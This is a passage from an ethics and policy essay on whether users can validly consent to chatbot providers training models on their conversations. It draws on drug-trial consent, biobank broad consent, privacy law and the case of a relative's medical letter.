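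Whether the woman's yes to this notice would be informed consent depends on how much she has to understand. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set a demanding standard in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They define informed consent as an autonomous authorization, given intentionally, with substantial understanding and without control by others. To have substantial understanding, she must grasp the facts that are material to her decision, including the fact that she is authorizing something. She doesn't need to know how things will turn out, so the unknown acknowledged in the notice's third paragraph is no obstacle in itself. But if she skims the notice and still believes that chats stay private, she has not given informed consent, however good the wording. The provider would need to add a check, such as "Could other people ever see part of this letter? Choose yes, no or don't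 know." Anyone who answered "no" would get a further explanation before the setting took effect.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver by which a person sets aside, for a particular purpose, a particular norm that would otherwise forbid an action. *Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* gives the example of a doctor, who needs no consent to ask how a patient feels, since no norm forbids the question, but does need it to operate. On this account, the notice is too vague about what the woman gives up. It should say: "We normally keep your conversations confidential. If you say yes, you allow us to use this one for training. You do not allow us to publish it, sell it or use it for advertising, and we must still take care that the model does not reveal it." This waiver would cover a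 leak that happened despite reasonable precautions, but not one caused by carelessness. The last paragraph matters so much on this account because the sister's claim to confidentiality is not the woman's to waive, so the provider would have to put the same notice to the sister.

On the usual view, doctors must disclose certain facts because the patient has to understand them for her consent to be valid. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, by Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, separates disclosure from understanding. The person has to understand only that she is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be consenting to. The duty to disclose is much wider and has a different basis: someone who withholds relevant information gains illegitimate control over her decision. On this account, the provider would have to show the woman the whole notice, but she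 could validly consent after reading little more than the first paragraph.

This standard is lenient towards inattentive users but strict with secretive companies. Even if the TGN1412 volunteers understood every word of their sheet, the deletion of "cytokine release" would still count against the validity of their consent. But it is hard to say how much "what she would be consenting to" includes. If the act is "training on my letter", repetition to strangers is a risk of that act that she need not have understood. If the act is "building a model that may show my letter to others", she must have understood that possibility. The provider chooses the description and has an interest in choosing the first. The safest wording would state the danger in the request itself: "May we train on this conversation, knowing that the model might repeat parts of it to other people?"

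Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy, but that either can undermine her consent, which has stricter requirements. Many writers instead hold that information matters because people who decide in ignorance are less autonomous. Suppose the woman leaves the setting on, under no pressure, without ever having heard of memorization. On Taylor's account, the decision is her own, but the provider still could not infer that she had consented. Companies therefore could not defend themselves by saying that users are adults who make their own choices. The provider also has a reason to offer her the available information, which is what the notice contains. A line such as "Please read the third paragraph before you answer, because without it your yes may not count as consent" would suit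 his account.

A person may also prefer not to know. The Supreme Court accepted in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not hear about them. A user could likewise choose "I don't want the details". Scrolling past a notice is much weaker evidence of that preference, since people also scroll when they are in a hurry or don't expect anything important.

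### Which safeguards make consent valid

Comparing training with a drug trial may make the provider look better than it should, because trial volunteers have protections that chatbot users mostly lack. An ethics committee reviews the plan, staff watch for harm and can stop the trial, only a few people take part at first, and volunteers who are harmed may receive compensation. We can imagine an honest trial without these protections to see which of them consent depends on.

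Suppose investigators truthfully tell a volunteer that no committee has reviewed their plan. He can still understand the danger and accept it, much as two friends can agree to climb a dangerous mountain without anybody's approval. But the trial might be wrong, because competent adults sometimes accept terrible risks and investigators should not always let them. Ethics review therefore mainly makes the risk acceptable. It can also improve the information people receive, but the history of the TGN1412 sheet suggests that review can make that information worse.

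Limiting the number of participants works in a similar way. It greatly reduces the damage a mistake can do, without changing what each volunteer understands. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that, after the disaster, the government's expert group recommended giving the first dose in such trials to one person and waiting before giving it to anyone else. That rule would have spared most of the six men without any change to their consent form. A provider could similarly train a small model on consenting users' conversations and test what it repeats before training a large one.

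Compensation for harm affects the fairness of a trial more than the validity of consent to it. The Royal Statistical Society wanted insurance for every participant in first-in-human studies on healthy volunteers, and noted that TeGenero had declared itself bankrupt after the trial. Payment for taking part can distort the decision to join, and a rule that takes the payment away from people who leave can keep them in a study they want to quit. Freedom to refuse and to withdraw bears directly on whether consent is voluntary. A provider that made its chatbot worse for people who opted out of training would undermine consent even if its notice were perfect.

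Monitoring and stopping rules reduce harm, but they also bear on consent, because a volunteer who knows about them knows roughly how far the experiment can go before somebody intervenes. If he agreed because of them, they are part of what he agreed to, and investigators who drop them are running a trial he never accepted. According to the TGN1412 information sheet, staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons". A volunteer might well have taken some comfort from this, but the ten-minute interval between doses was too short for anyone to learn from one man's reaction before infusing the next.

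The analogy between the trial and the letter is weakest on monitoring. Clinic staff took the volunteers' blood and could see them fall ill. If a model repeats the sister's diagnosis to a stranger, the stranger may not realize that the text is real, and the provider and the sisters may never hear of it. Investigators who say "we do not know" are also promising to find out, since that is the purpose of a trial, while a provider that says the same may have no plan to do so. And each volunteer risked his own health, whereas the woman would mainly be risking her sister's privacy.

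Irreversibility is a less important difference than it seems. Each infusion of the antibody TGN1412 lasted only three to six minutes, and nobody could easily remove the antibody afterwards. If people can consent to that, the difficulty of removing a letter from a model's weights does not by itself invalidate consent, though they need to be told about that difficulty first.

### When "we do not know" becomes a blank cheque

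Providers have an obvious motive to favor this view, since an admission of ignorance is easy to make and may shift responsibility to the user. The warning that a study "may involve risks that are currently unforeseen" is true of every first-in-human trial, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. A notice that "AI systems can behave unexpectedly" is just as uninformative, because it applies equally to a cake recipe and a diagnosis and gives users no reason to treat them differently.

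Acknowledging an unknown informs the person consenting when it comes with limits: the kind of harm, the worst case, who might see the data, and what tests have found so far. Without these, she is no better informed than someone who signs an open-ended promise to pay. The provider must also be able to keep to these limits, and do so. Her consent doesn't extend to later purposes outside the limits unless she agreed to a range of uses under stated rules, as donors to research biobanks do.

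The provider also can't rely on "we do not know" for things it has chosen not to learn. A company that could test for memorization at modest cost, but declines to because the results might alarm people, is in much the same position as the obstetrician who kept quiet so that her patients would not ask for caesareans. Its statement is true but misleading, because the person consenting will assume that somebody has tried to find out.

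The admission also does not stay valid forever. Suppose she says yes to the notice, with her sister's agreement, and a year later the provider discovers a simple prompt that makes its models repeat medical letters. If the provider goes on training new models on her conversation without telling her, it can no longer rely on her consent, because it now knows about a risk she accepted as unknown.

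## The view that people consent to an institution and its safeguards

The woman who agrees to training cannot check whether the company keeps testing its models for leaks, or whether it would tell her about one, so she has to rely on it. Some philosophers think this reliance can make up for part of what she doesn't know, if the rules governing the company protect her power to decide.

### Radical ignorance

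The philosopher Etye Steinberg defends this view in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). Much like Müller, he starts from the fact that some AI systems can change how they work over time, so a person who accepts the terms of service cannot know what she is agreeing to in the future. Steinberg calls this "radical ignorance" and grants that it makes informed consent to such systems impossible. But he argues that people are just as ignorant in some other settings where their consent seems good enough. He concludes that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, provided certain institutional conditions protect the person's autonomy.

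Surgery shows how this could work. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot know what the surgeon will find, or watch what he does about it. But professional rules confine him to the operation she agreed to, except in an emergency. Colleagues are in the room, and she can complain or sue afterwards. Few people would think the same permission gave a stranger with a scalpel the same right to cut, even if she knew as much about what would happen.

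Under the notice for the letter, consent depended on what the woman had learned about the danger. Steinberg thinks consent also depends on facts that no notice can create, such as whether anyone can stop the company from breaking its promises. In his profile on the website of the research project Liberalism Rekindled, he describes the relevant norms as part of the "background" to consent.

His premise fits chatbots only loosely, since their weights do not usually change during use. But a provider may train later models on the woman's conversation, and she knows no more about those models than she would about a system that rewrote itself.

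### Consent as a continuing relationship

Kim and Routledge (2021) reach a similar position in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. They describe consent as a four-part transaction in which one party consents to another's doing something to her under some explanation. With learning systems, the explanation a company gives in advance must be incomplete, because companies use these systems to find patterns that nobody specified. They accept that a user who agrees to every unknown risk may give consent of a sort, but of too low a quality to justify much.

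The company can give the user an assurance in place of the missing information. By asking for her consent, it invites her to trust that it will behave accountably when something unforeseen happens, much as a person making a promise invites someone to rely on it. Her trust is reasonable only if she has evidence for it, and Kim and Routledge think the right evidence is the company's readiness to explain itself later.

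They distinguish two rights. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial explanation". When the Apple Card launched in 2019, David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A company representative blamed the algorithm. Without a specific account of what happened, Jamie could not tell what needed correcting or who should correct it, and an apology would have meant little.

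The "updating explanation" is for everyone whose data the company continues to use, whether or not they were harmed. Kim and Routledge compare the user to a patient whose surgeon removes some tissue. Researchers may later want the tissue for a use nobody foresaw at the time, so she should be able to veto that use when it arises. Users should also adjust their trust as the evidence changes, which they cannot do if they are told nothing.

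If a model repeated the sister's diagnosis, the provider could probably establish that it had selected the conversation and that its filter had missed the illness. It might never find out why the weights retained this passage and not another. Kim and Routledge want the kind of account that a wrongdoer owes a victim, which does not require the technical explanation a computer scientist would want. Timing is a harder problem, because an explanation that arrives a year later lets the woman stop trusting the company, but strangers may already have read about the illness.

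### Consent to studies that nobody has designed

Medical research has long dealt with this problem through biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for future studies. Many biobanks ask for broad consent, which is permission for a range of future uses under stated rules, before anyone knows what those uses will be.

The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, requires researchers to describe the types of research to donors well enough that a reasonable person would expect her consent to permit the studies that follow (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). They must also say which kinds of institutions might use the material and for how long, though the period may be indefinite. Researchers who do not plan to give donors details of each study must warn them that they will not receive those details and "might have chosen not to consent"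 to some of the studies. A donor who reads this warning knows that she is giving up decisions she might have cared about.

The rule also protects people who refuse broad consent. An institutional review board, the committee that oversees such research, can sometimes waive the need for consent, but not for them. The protection is weaker once researchers remove identifiers from the material. They may then use it in new studies without asking again, as long as the original consent form mentioned this possibility. The Netflix case showed that removing names does not always keep people anonymous.

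In the EU, consent normally has to be specific. Recital 33, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of the GDPR, relaxes this for science: people may consent to an area of research if the researchers keep to recognised ethical standards. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published draft guidelines on the subject for consultation. Under the draft, researchers who rely on broad consent would have to add safeguards "to compensate for the lack of purpose specification". The EDPB's examples of safeguards for research include independent or ethical oversight, secure processing environments and conditions on further use. This requirement matches Steinberg's idea that protection can make up for missing information.

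The limits of this idea are uncertain. *Broad Consent*, from the Irish research ethics site Beaumont Ethics, quotes earlier EDPB advice that called for narrower research areas and an "obvious link" to the context in which researchers collected the data. LNDS, Luxembourg's national data service, has asked the EDPB to consider how Recital 33 fits with the requirement that consent be specific and informed.

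A chatbot provider could not simply adopt this model. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that commercially funded work, such as a drug company's clinical trial, can count as scientific research under the draft, while a retailer's analysis of sales data for marketing does not. The EDPB lists six factors, including ethical standards, verifiability and independence. A company that trains its next product on customers' conversations and lets no outsider check the work would struggle to meet several of them.

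The 2016 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei sets an ethical standard for biobanks and health databases. When a biobank keeps material for multiple and indefinite uses, consent is valid only if donors have adequate information about its purpose, risks, access rules and governance. An independent ethics committee has to approve the biobank, which also needs a plan for the material in case it closes or changes owner. Donors can understand the institution that will choose future studies even though they cannot yet understand the studies themselves.

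Dynamic consent means asking people again as each project takes shape, usually through a website or an app. The EDPB would let researchers combine it with broad consent. Pistilli and Trevelin want something similar for AI, with permissions that change as systems gain new abilities. Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* that people then have to manage their choices constantly and may tire of it.

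In 2025 Barnes and colleagues proposed "demonstrated consent" to spare donors this work. A blockchain, a ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, would record what happened to each sample. Each sample would have its own digital token showing where the biobank stores it and what the donor has permitted. A language model would answer donors' questions about the studies.

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published a series of commentaries on the proposal. Alexiou and colleagues call it promising but question much of its design. A permanent ledger conflicts with the GDPR's right to erasure. The language model's answers may be made up, and donors cannot check them because they see the ledger only through the model. Since a service provider would run the ledger privately, an ordinary database might work as well. People who already distrust medical research might also find the arrangement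 opaque. In another commentary, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues object that having the model reword the request for each donor makes it harder to establish what each one agreed to.

In the case of the letter, such a ledger could show that the provider had trained two models on the conversation, but not whether either model had memorized the diagnosis.

### The Havasupai samples and the sale of 23andMe

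In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon. Many of them believed they were helping to explain the tribe's high rate of diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to the causes of behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation at the university. Members sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the blood.

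Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid. Research on schizophrenia arguably fits the words of the form, but research on migration does not. The migration research would probably also fail the test in today's Common Rule, since a reasonable donor would not have expected it. The donors had dealt with a reputable university, but no one asked them before the new studies began.

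23andMe sold DNA tests by post and invited its customers to contribute their data to research. In 2023 hackers got into about 14,000 accounts by using passwords that customers had reused from other websites. They then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to collect information about 6.9 million people. In March 2025 the company, which had about 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy and looked for a buyer. Its privacy statement allowed it to transfer customers' data in such a case.

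The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for 23andMe. More than two dozen states sued to block a sale without customers' express consent, and by June about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data. A nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of 23andMe's founders, eventually bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests. This outcome was milder than many people had feared, but customers who had trusted one company had no say in who would succeed it. They could only delete their data or accept the new owner.

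### Whether a chatbot provider meets the conditions

Biobank rules and these two failures suggest that, in place of full information, an institution would have to offer independent oversight, stable terms, notice of new uses, a real way to withdraw, and accountability for harm.

Oversight is the largest gap. An ethics committee can refuse a study before it starts, but a provider generally doesn't need such a committee's approval to train on its customers' conversations. Regulators can investigate and impose fines, mostly after the event. Outside experts may usefully test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but they do not decide whether the company may use this woman's letter. Even institutions with a tradition of ethics review struggle with AI. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2025 survey of healthcare organizations in which only 8 percent were "very confident"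 that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal approval process for introducing AI.

Terms are hard to keep stable when the product keeps changing. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) discusses medical systems that continue to learn after release. Standard information about a treatment may not be enough for consent to such systems, and the manufacturer may be unable to describe the risks of the version that treats a particular patient. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that updates can undermine what users have learned from experience, so somebody has to identify the changes that matter and explain them in a usable form.

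It would be unreasonable to ask a provider to stop improving its models, but the provider could promise to keep each conversation under the terms in force when the user typed it. Providers usually reserve the right to change their terms. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began training on consumers' chats unless users opted out, though it excluded old chats that users did not resume.

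Notice of new uses would be easier, because a provider could draw on its existing records, though OpenAI's help pages offer no such notice. The notice would have to be specific. Kim and Routledge describe Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" page, where a user might learn only that some organization had uploaded a list with her on it, which they call better than nothing but not specific enough to be meaningful. To avoid exhausting people, a provider could notify them only of changes a reasonable person would want to know about, such as a sale of the company, publication of the weights or the discovery of a leak.

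Providers do best at letting people leave. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep using the service, so she loses little by refusing. Someone whose employer requires a chatbot has less choice, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* calls consent "de facto meaningless" where a government introduces AI without keeping an alternative available. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* describes people who set their own limits, for instance by holding phone-free gatherings. Such limits don't protect a person whose relatives paste her letters into a chatbot. Leaving also works better for future data than for past data, because while Arizona State could return vials of blood, nobody can simply remove a letter from a model's weights.

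Nobody can hold a provider to account for a leak that goes unnoticed, and contracts can limit its liability for leaks that are discovered. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids consent forms that release researchers from liability for negligence, but OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for users outside Europe, capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Even a company that accepts responsibility may be unable to pay, and 23andMe's customers had to pursue their claims over the hacking in its bankruptcy.

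A provider with an easy opt-out but weak oversight and little liability is mostly asking people to trust its good intentions. Kim and Routledge think it is often unreasonable to expect such goodwill in commercial relationships, so they look for commitments that a company is accountable for. The institutional argument therefore currently supports consent to a well-run biobank much better than consent to training by a typical chatbot provider.

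### Trust in place of a decision

Even if a provider fixed all this, it would face a more basic objection. Good oversight might make training acceptable, but that doesn't mean the woman has agreed to it. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that many medical decisions are justified by beneficence and justice, meaning concern for people's welfare and for fair treatment, and not by the patient's autonomy. If a committee has already weighed the risks on the woman's behalf, her click may add very little to the justification, and calling the result consent would disguise who made the decision. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician was similarly asking her patient to trust her when she did not mention the danger to the baby.

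Wilkinson and Levy (2024) begin a reply in *Scaffolding informed consent*. People always depend on others for much of what they know when they exercise their autonomy, and current approaches to consent often ignore this. A patient who trusts her doctor that a drug has passed its trials still decides for herself whether to take it. Similarly, a donor can rely on a committee to reject reckless studies and still decide for herself whether to join the biobank.

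That reply works only if the institution leaves some decisions to the user. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* draws on the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is used kindly. On this view, people can consent with less information only if their decisions remain voluntary. A filter that removes names makes training safer, but it leaves all the power with the provider. A duty to ask before any new use gives the user some of that power, as do a right to leave and an outside body that can enforce both. These safeguards come closest to what Steinberg means by protecting autonomy, while filters and secure servers mainly protect welfare.

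It is less clear how much the woman must know about the safeguards. A surgical patient does not need to know who regulates the hospital, and Steinberg would presumably not require it. But if safeguards are to replace information the woman would otherwise need, she should at least know that they exist and what they do not protect, as the Declaration of Taipei expects of biobank donors. Otherwise they may make her safer, but she will not have relied on them in her decision.

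A well-governed provider might protect her sister better than a careless one would, but that protection does not make up for her sister's missing consent.

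## The view that something other than consent should justify the processing

Müller, Steinberg and the defenders of the acknowledged unknown disagree about what consent requires, but they all ask whether the woman's consent could be good enough. Some legal scholars and ethicists think that people can sometimes give good enough consent to the use of their data, but that this consent justifies very little, and far less than companies and lawmakers expect. They think most of the justification has to come from something else, such as duties on the provider or rules about which uses are acceptable at all. The sister's missing consent is a good reason to take this view seriously.

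### Why a valid yes may justify little

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American law professor Daniel Solove criticizes "privacy self-management", his term for the approach in which lawmakers give people rights over their data and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. Once a person consents, nearly any use becomes legitimate. Solove objects that even a careful person can't do this weighing, because too many organizations hold her data for her to deal with each one separately, and many harms come from combining data that different organizations collected over the years. A woman could decide sensibly about a pharmacy receipt, a parking record near a clinic and a letter about "the results", and still misjudge what they reveal together.

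Solove did not call for abolishing consent, because paternalistic rules deny people choice even more directly. He calls this the consent dilemma. His 2013 proposals were moderate. He argued that people should manage their privacy selectively, and that privacy law should have more substantive rules and focus more on what happens to data after it is collected.

By *Murky Consent* (2024), he had given up on making most privacy consent meaningful and called it a fiction. Although he has studied privacy for more than 25 years, he says he doesn't know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To decide properly, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine the data its algorithms learn from, and then do the same for thousands of other organizations. A good notice might inform the woman about one letter, but if every organization sent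 her notices like that, she would soon stop reading them.

Solove also suspects that stricter procedures may backfire. Many people click "accept" on European cookie banners just to make them disappear. The company then has a record of express consent, which might embolden it to do more with the data. If he is right, a provider with recorded consent to the notice about the letter might treat the letter less cautiously than one that knew its permission was doubtful.

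Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, distinguish three kinds of defective consent, which they call unwitting, coerced and incapacitated. A user who has never heard of the training setting consents unwittingly, if she consents at all. Someone whose employer makes him use the chatbot may be coerced, and a young child lacks the capacity to agree. They argue that consent works best when people rarely have to choose, can easily picture the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. A notice that appeared only when someone pasted in sensitive information such as a diagnosis would meet these criteria fairly well. A general setting that covers all future conversations would meet them poorly, because the person who accepts it can't picture the letter she will paste in next year. Solove's argument about numbers therefore applies mainly to routine requests,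 and he accepts that clear consent is possible in some circumstances.

### Duties that consent does not cancel

Medicine does not rely on consent alone. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) point out that by the time a research volunteer sees a consent form, reviewers have already judged whether the study's risks are reasonable, so "the individual's signature is not the sole gatekeeper of welfare." They argue that consent and anonymization have been the only gatekeepers for personal data, and have spared companies from having to defend what they do with it. Elettra Bietti is harsher in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019), arguing that relying on consent burdens people with decisions they cannot meaningfully make and makes the alternatives harder to discuss.

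Spector-Bagdady and London fear that AI will bring this habit into medicine. They compare a chatbot that screens patients for depression before a therapy appointment with software that warns staff when a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient can decline the chatbot, but usually neither patients nor clinicians can opt out of the sepsis alert. The hospital needs good evidence that both tools are safe, effective and fair before it decides which uses to leave to the patient's choice. If a doctor has credible reason to think that a tool is faulty, telling the patient and collecting a signature does not make it acceptable to use.

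Training on conversations resembles both tools. As with the chatbot, the provider can let a woman keep her conversations out. But she can't choose her own filter or tests for memorization, because everyone whose data goes into the model depends on the same ones.

This limits what a provider gains by admitting ignorance. If the provider tells a user "we have not measured this" and she agrees to training anyway, her consent might be valid, but on Spector-Bagdady and London's reasoning the provider owed her the test whatever she agreed to. Someone can therefore think that consent to an unknown is valid but excuses the provider from very little.

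### The people who never agreed

To ask the sister for consent, the provider would have to identify her from the letter, contact her and reveal that someone had shared her diagnosis with a chatbot. The letter may also mention her husband, her children and her doctor. Other users write about their bosses, former partners and patients. Tracking down all these people would be impractical and would invade their privacy. The provider could instead exclude every conversation that mentions an identifiable person, but it would lose much of its data, and its software would miss some of the mentions.

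If training required the consent of everyone concerned, providers would have to stop training on most personal conversations. Some people would welcome that, but anyone who wants the training to continue needs a justification that covers people who were never asked for their consent.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's consent can affect others, because what a company learns from people who share their data often applies to people who don't. They call this the "tyranny of the minority" and give the example of Target's pregnancy predictions. Target knew that some customers were pregnant because they had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for what was distinctive about these women's shopping and then searched for the same pattern in everyone else's records. Target could therefore identify a woman as likely to be pregnant even if she had never joined the registry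 or told the company anything.

One person's refusal can make little difference to what a company can infer. Suppose 10,000 people who use certain phrases in their messages let a company see their medical records, and 30 percent of them have a particular illness. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point. The company can infer that anyone else who writes this way has roughly a 30 percent chance of having the illness. If one of the 10,000 had refused, the estimate would have moved by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The inference is only sound if those who consent resemble those who don't, and people with something to hide may be less willing to take part. But each refusal matters less as the group becomes more representative.

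A language model could learn such patterns from the conversations of consenting users. It might learn which worries and phrases tend to accompany an illness, and later guess at the health of a stranger who has mentioned only that she is tired. This could happen to the sister even if nobody had pasted in her letter.

Refusal is much more effective against memorization. If the woman says no and nobody else shares the letter, a model can't train on it and so can't memorize it. She therefore still has a good reason to refuse, although the argument from inference shows that refusing cannot protect her family from everything a model might reveal about them. Controls on other services have similar gaps. Data & Society gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking on social media but has it on for a ride-hailing app.

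### Four responses to failing consent

The problems with consent extend well beyond privacy. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) trace them through American law on plea bargains, sexual relations and labor contracts, and through international treaties. They find that reformers in all these fields resort to the same four responses.

The most common response is to define consent down by accepting a weak form of it as valid. For model training, a user would count as having agreed if she never turned off a setting that was on by default. In *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* (2025), Lemley shows how far American contract law has gone in this direction. Courts in many jurisdictions enforce website terms that a consumer had no way of seeing, and some terms have the consumer agree in advance to changes that nobody has yet specified. Levinson and Pozen concede that weak consent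 has some value, since it leaves people some room to choose and spares everyone the burden of doing better. They also recall a more candid version from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who proposed in 1960 that someone who signs a standard form gives blanket assent to any terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent". A court using his test would ask whether the company could reasonably include training on the woman's letter in its terms, regardless of what she knew about training.

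Lawmakers can also abandon consent and decide for themselves what to forbid, require or allow. They might ban training on conversations about health, or permit it for providers that meet a standard for removing identifying details. They could try to reproduce what people would have agreed to under ideal conditions, or impose the outcome they think best. The first approach would at least consider the sister, who would probably not have agreed to let strangers read her diagnosis.

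A third response is to strengthen the rules that protect consent, as the EU has done. A provider would keep training off until the user had seen a clear notice and agreed. Levinson and Pozen expect such reforms to help only marginally. Required disclosures often give people too little information, too much, or the wrong kind, and they don't help the sister or reduce the difference in power between a user and a large technology company.

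Levinson and Pozen prefer to change the conditions in which people consent. Competition rules could weaken dominant companies, so that people who disliked one provider's terms could switch to another. Users could also bargain together, as workers do through unions. An association of chatbot users might demand regular tests for memorization, compensation for leaks and the exclusion of medical conversations. But collective bargaining involves what Levinson and Pozen call a "consent–consent tradeoff", because a group gains bargaining power partly by binding its members, including those who would have chosen differently. A patient with a rare disease who wanted future models to learn from her case might find that her association had agreed to rule that out. It is also unclear who would bargain for people who appear only in other people's conversations.

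Levinson and Pozen think the case for relying on consent is weakest where people value it mainly as a means to something else and it keeps failing to achieve it. They suggest data privacy as an example, since rules could protect privacy without anyone's consent, perhaps better than consent does. This argument is persuasive about leaks. The woman wants strangers not to read the letter, and an effective rule would serve her as well as an effective choice. But some people object to taking part at all, like Winograd's user who would refuse to help build a weapon. No safety standard would answer her objection, because being able to say no matters to her in itself.

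### What could take consent's place

Solove would keep a weak kind of consent and surround it with duties. What he calls "murky consent" gives a company a limited licence to use data, which a regulator or court can declare invalid if the company breaches any of four duties:

- The company must ask in a way that fits the risk. An opt-out may be enough for trivial uses, while dangerous ones need an opt-in and perhaps a warning that slows people down.
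- It must not thwart people's reasonable expectations. Solove's example is a company that wants to train AI on its customers' data and simply adds a line to its privacy notice. If customers would not reasonably expect such training, the new line would not be enough, even if they clicked to accept it.
- It must put their interests before its own.
- It must not expose them, or society, to unreasonable risk.

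The last duty allows risks that are worth taking. As Solove says, a person can consent to being a firefighter but not to being put at risk by flammable products. In the case of the family's medical letter, somebody would have to weigh how likely and how serious a leak would be against the benefit of training on this kind of conversation. One family's letter probably adds very little to a model, so even a modest risk might be unreasonable.

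The third duty, loyalty, has attracted the most interest. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog propose it as a remedy for companies that exploit the people who trust them with data, and they acknowledge that many people wonder what it would require. Model training shows why, because its benefits go mainly to the provider and to future users. A strict duty might therefore forbid training on the letter, whereas a lax one might allow it as long as the woman came to no harm. Loyalty also doesn't cover the sister, because a company owes it to the people who entrust it with their data, and she entrusted the provider with nothing. The duty to avoid unreasonable risk protects her better, because it can cover harm to people outside the relationship.

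Limits based on social context would cover her too. Nissenbaum's idea is that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Someone who writes to her sister about a diagnosis probably expects the sister to mention it to her husband, and might not mind if the sister gets help with a reply. She does not expect the news to reach a company's training data. On this approach, training on the letter would be wrong because it breaks the norms under which the writer shared it, whatever the recipient clicked. The weakness is that norms for chatbots are still forming, and providers help to form them. If every provider trains on conversations for long enough, people may come to expect it. Solove's duty about reasonable expectations has the same weakness, which may be why he insists that courts and regulators should not defer to companies about what is reasonable.

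Some uses may be bad enough to prohibit. *Against AI Half Measures* calls on lawmakers to stop treating AI systems as inevitable and ask whether some of them should exist at all. A narrow ban might stop providers from publishing the weights of models trained on private conversations, because nobody could recall the copies if a leak were discovered. That ban would protect the sister without anyone having to find her. A ban on all training with medical conversations would protect her more fully, but it would also override patients who wanted to contribute and prevent any improvements their data might have made.

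### What a person loses when others decide

These replacements take decisions away from the people concerned, which worries Solove. He notes that some people are glad to trade their data for free services, and that lawmakers who overrode every imperfect choice would have to manage almost every use of data in detail. A regulator might also misjudge the woman's interests by treating a one in a million chance of a leak as negligible when she, knowing what the illness would mean for her sister's job, did not. In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, a response to Solove, Elvy (2024) looks instead for ways to make consent more meaningful.

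Providers could also benefit if the duties that replaced consent were vague or badly enforced, because they could then do more with people's data than before. This is one reason campaigners oppose letting companies train AI on the basis of legitimate interests in the EU. Solove agrees that his approach would fail without rigorous enforcement. He wants companies to remain unsure whether their licence is valid, so that they act cautiously. But large providers, which can afford lawyers and fines, may tolerate that uncertainty more easily than small ones.

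Enforcement also depends on who is in office. Khan, Levine and Nguyen (2025), who wrote *After Notice and Choice*, are former officials of the Federal Trade Commission, the main privacy enforcer in the United States. They say that for much of its history the agency left the public vulnerable by relying on companies to regulate themselves through privacy notices. They want it to act directly against unfair uses of data and see support for this in both parties, but they admit that a change of administration has made the agency's direction uncertain. Users who have a working off switch can use it regardless of the agency's priorities.

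The best reply to these objections is that people can keep the right to refuse even if their consent no longer justifies the processing. Drug regulation already works roughly this way. Regulators keep drugs off the market when the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and patients may decline the drugs that remain. If training followed the same rule, a provider would have to meet its duties before using anyone's conversations, even with their consent, and leave out anyone who refused. Solove's emphasis on consent that people can always revoke fits this arrangement, as does Spector-Bagdady and London's view that patients should choose among tools that have already passed a test. Barocas and Nissenbaum say explicitly that consent still has a role.

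This arrangement addresses the complaint about lost power better than the complaint about paternalism. The woman can still stop the provider from using her letter, but she cannot authorize a use that the regulator considers too risky, however well she understands it. That limit seems reasonable when her sister bears much of the risk, but it is harder to defend when someone wants to share only her own story.

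The sister's right to refuse would be hard to use. She would first have to learn that the letter was in the provider's records. To object, she might then have to give the company her name and enough detail to find the letter, and the search could fail if the filter had already removed her name from the training data. A duty that applies without any request would protect her more reliably.

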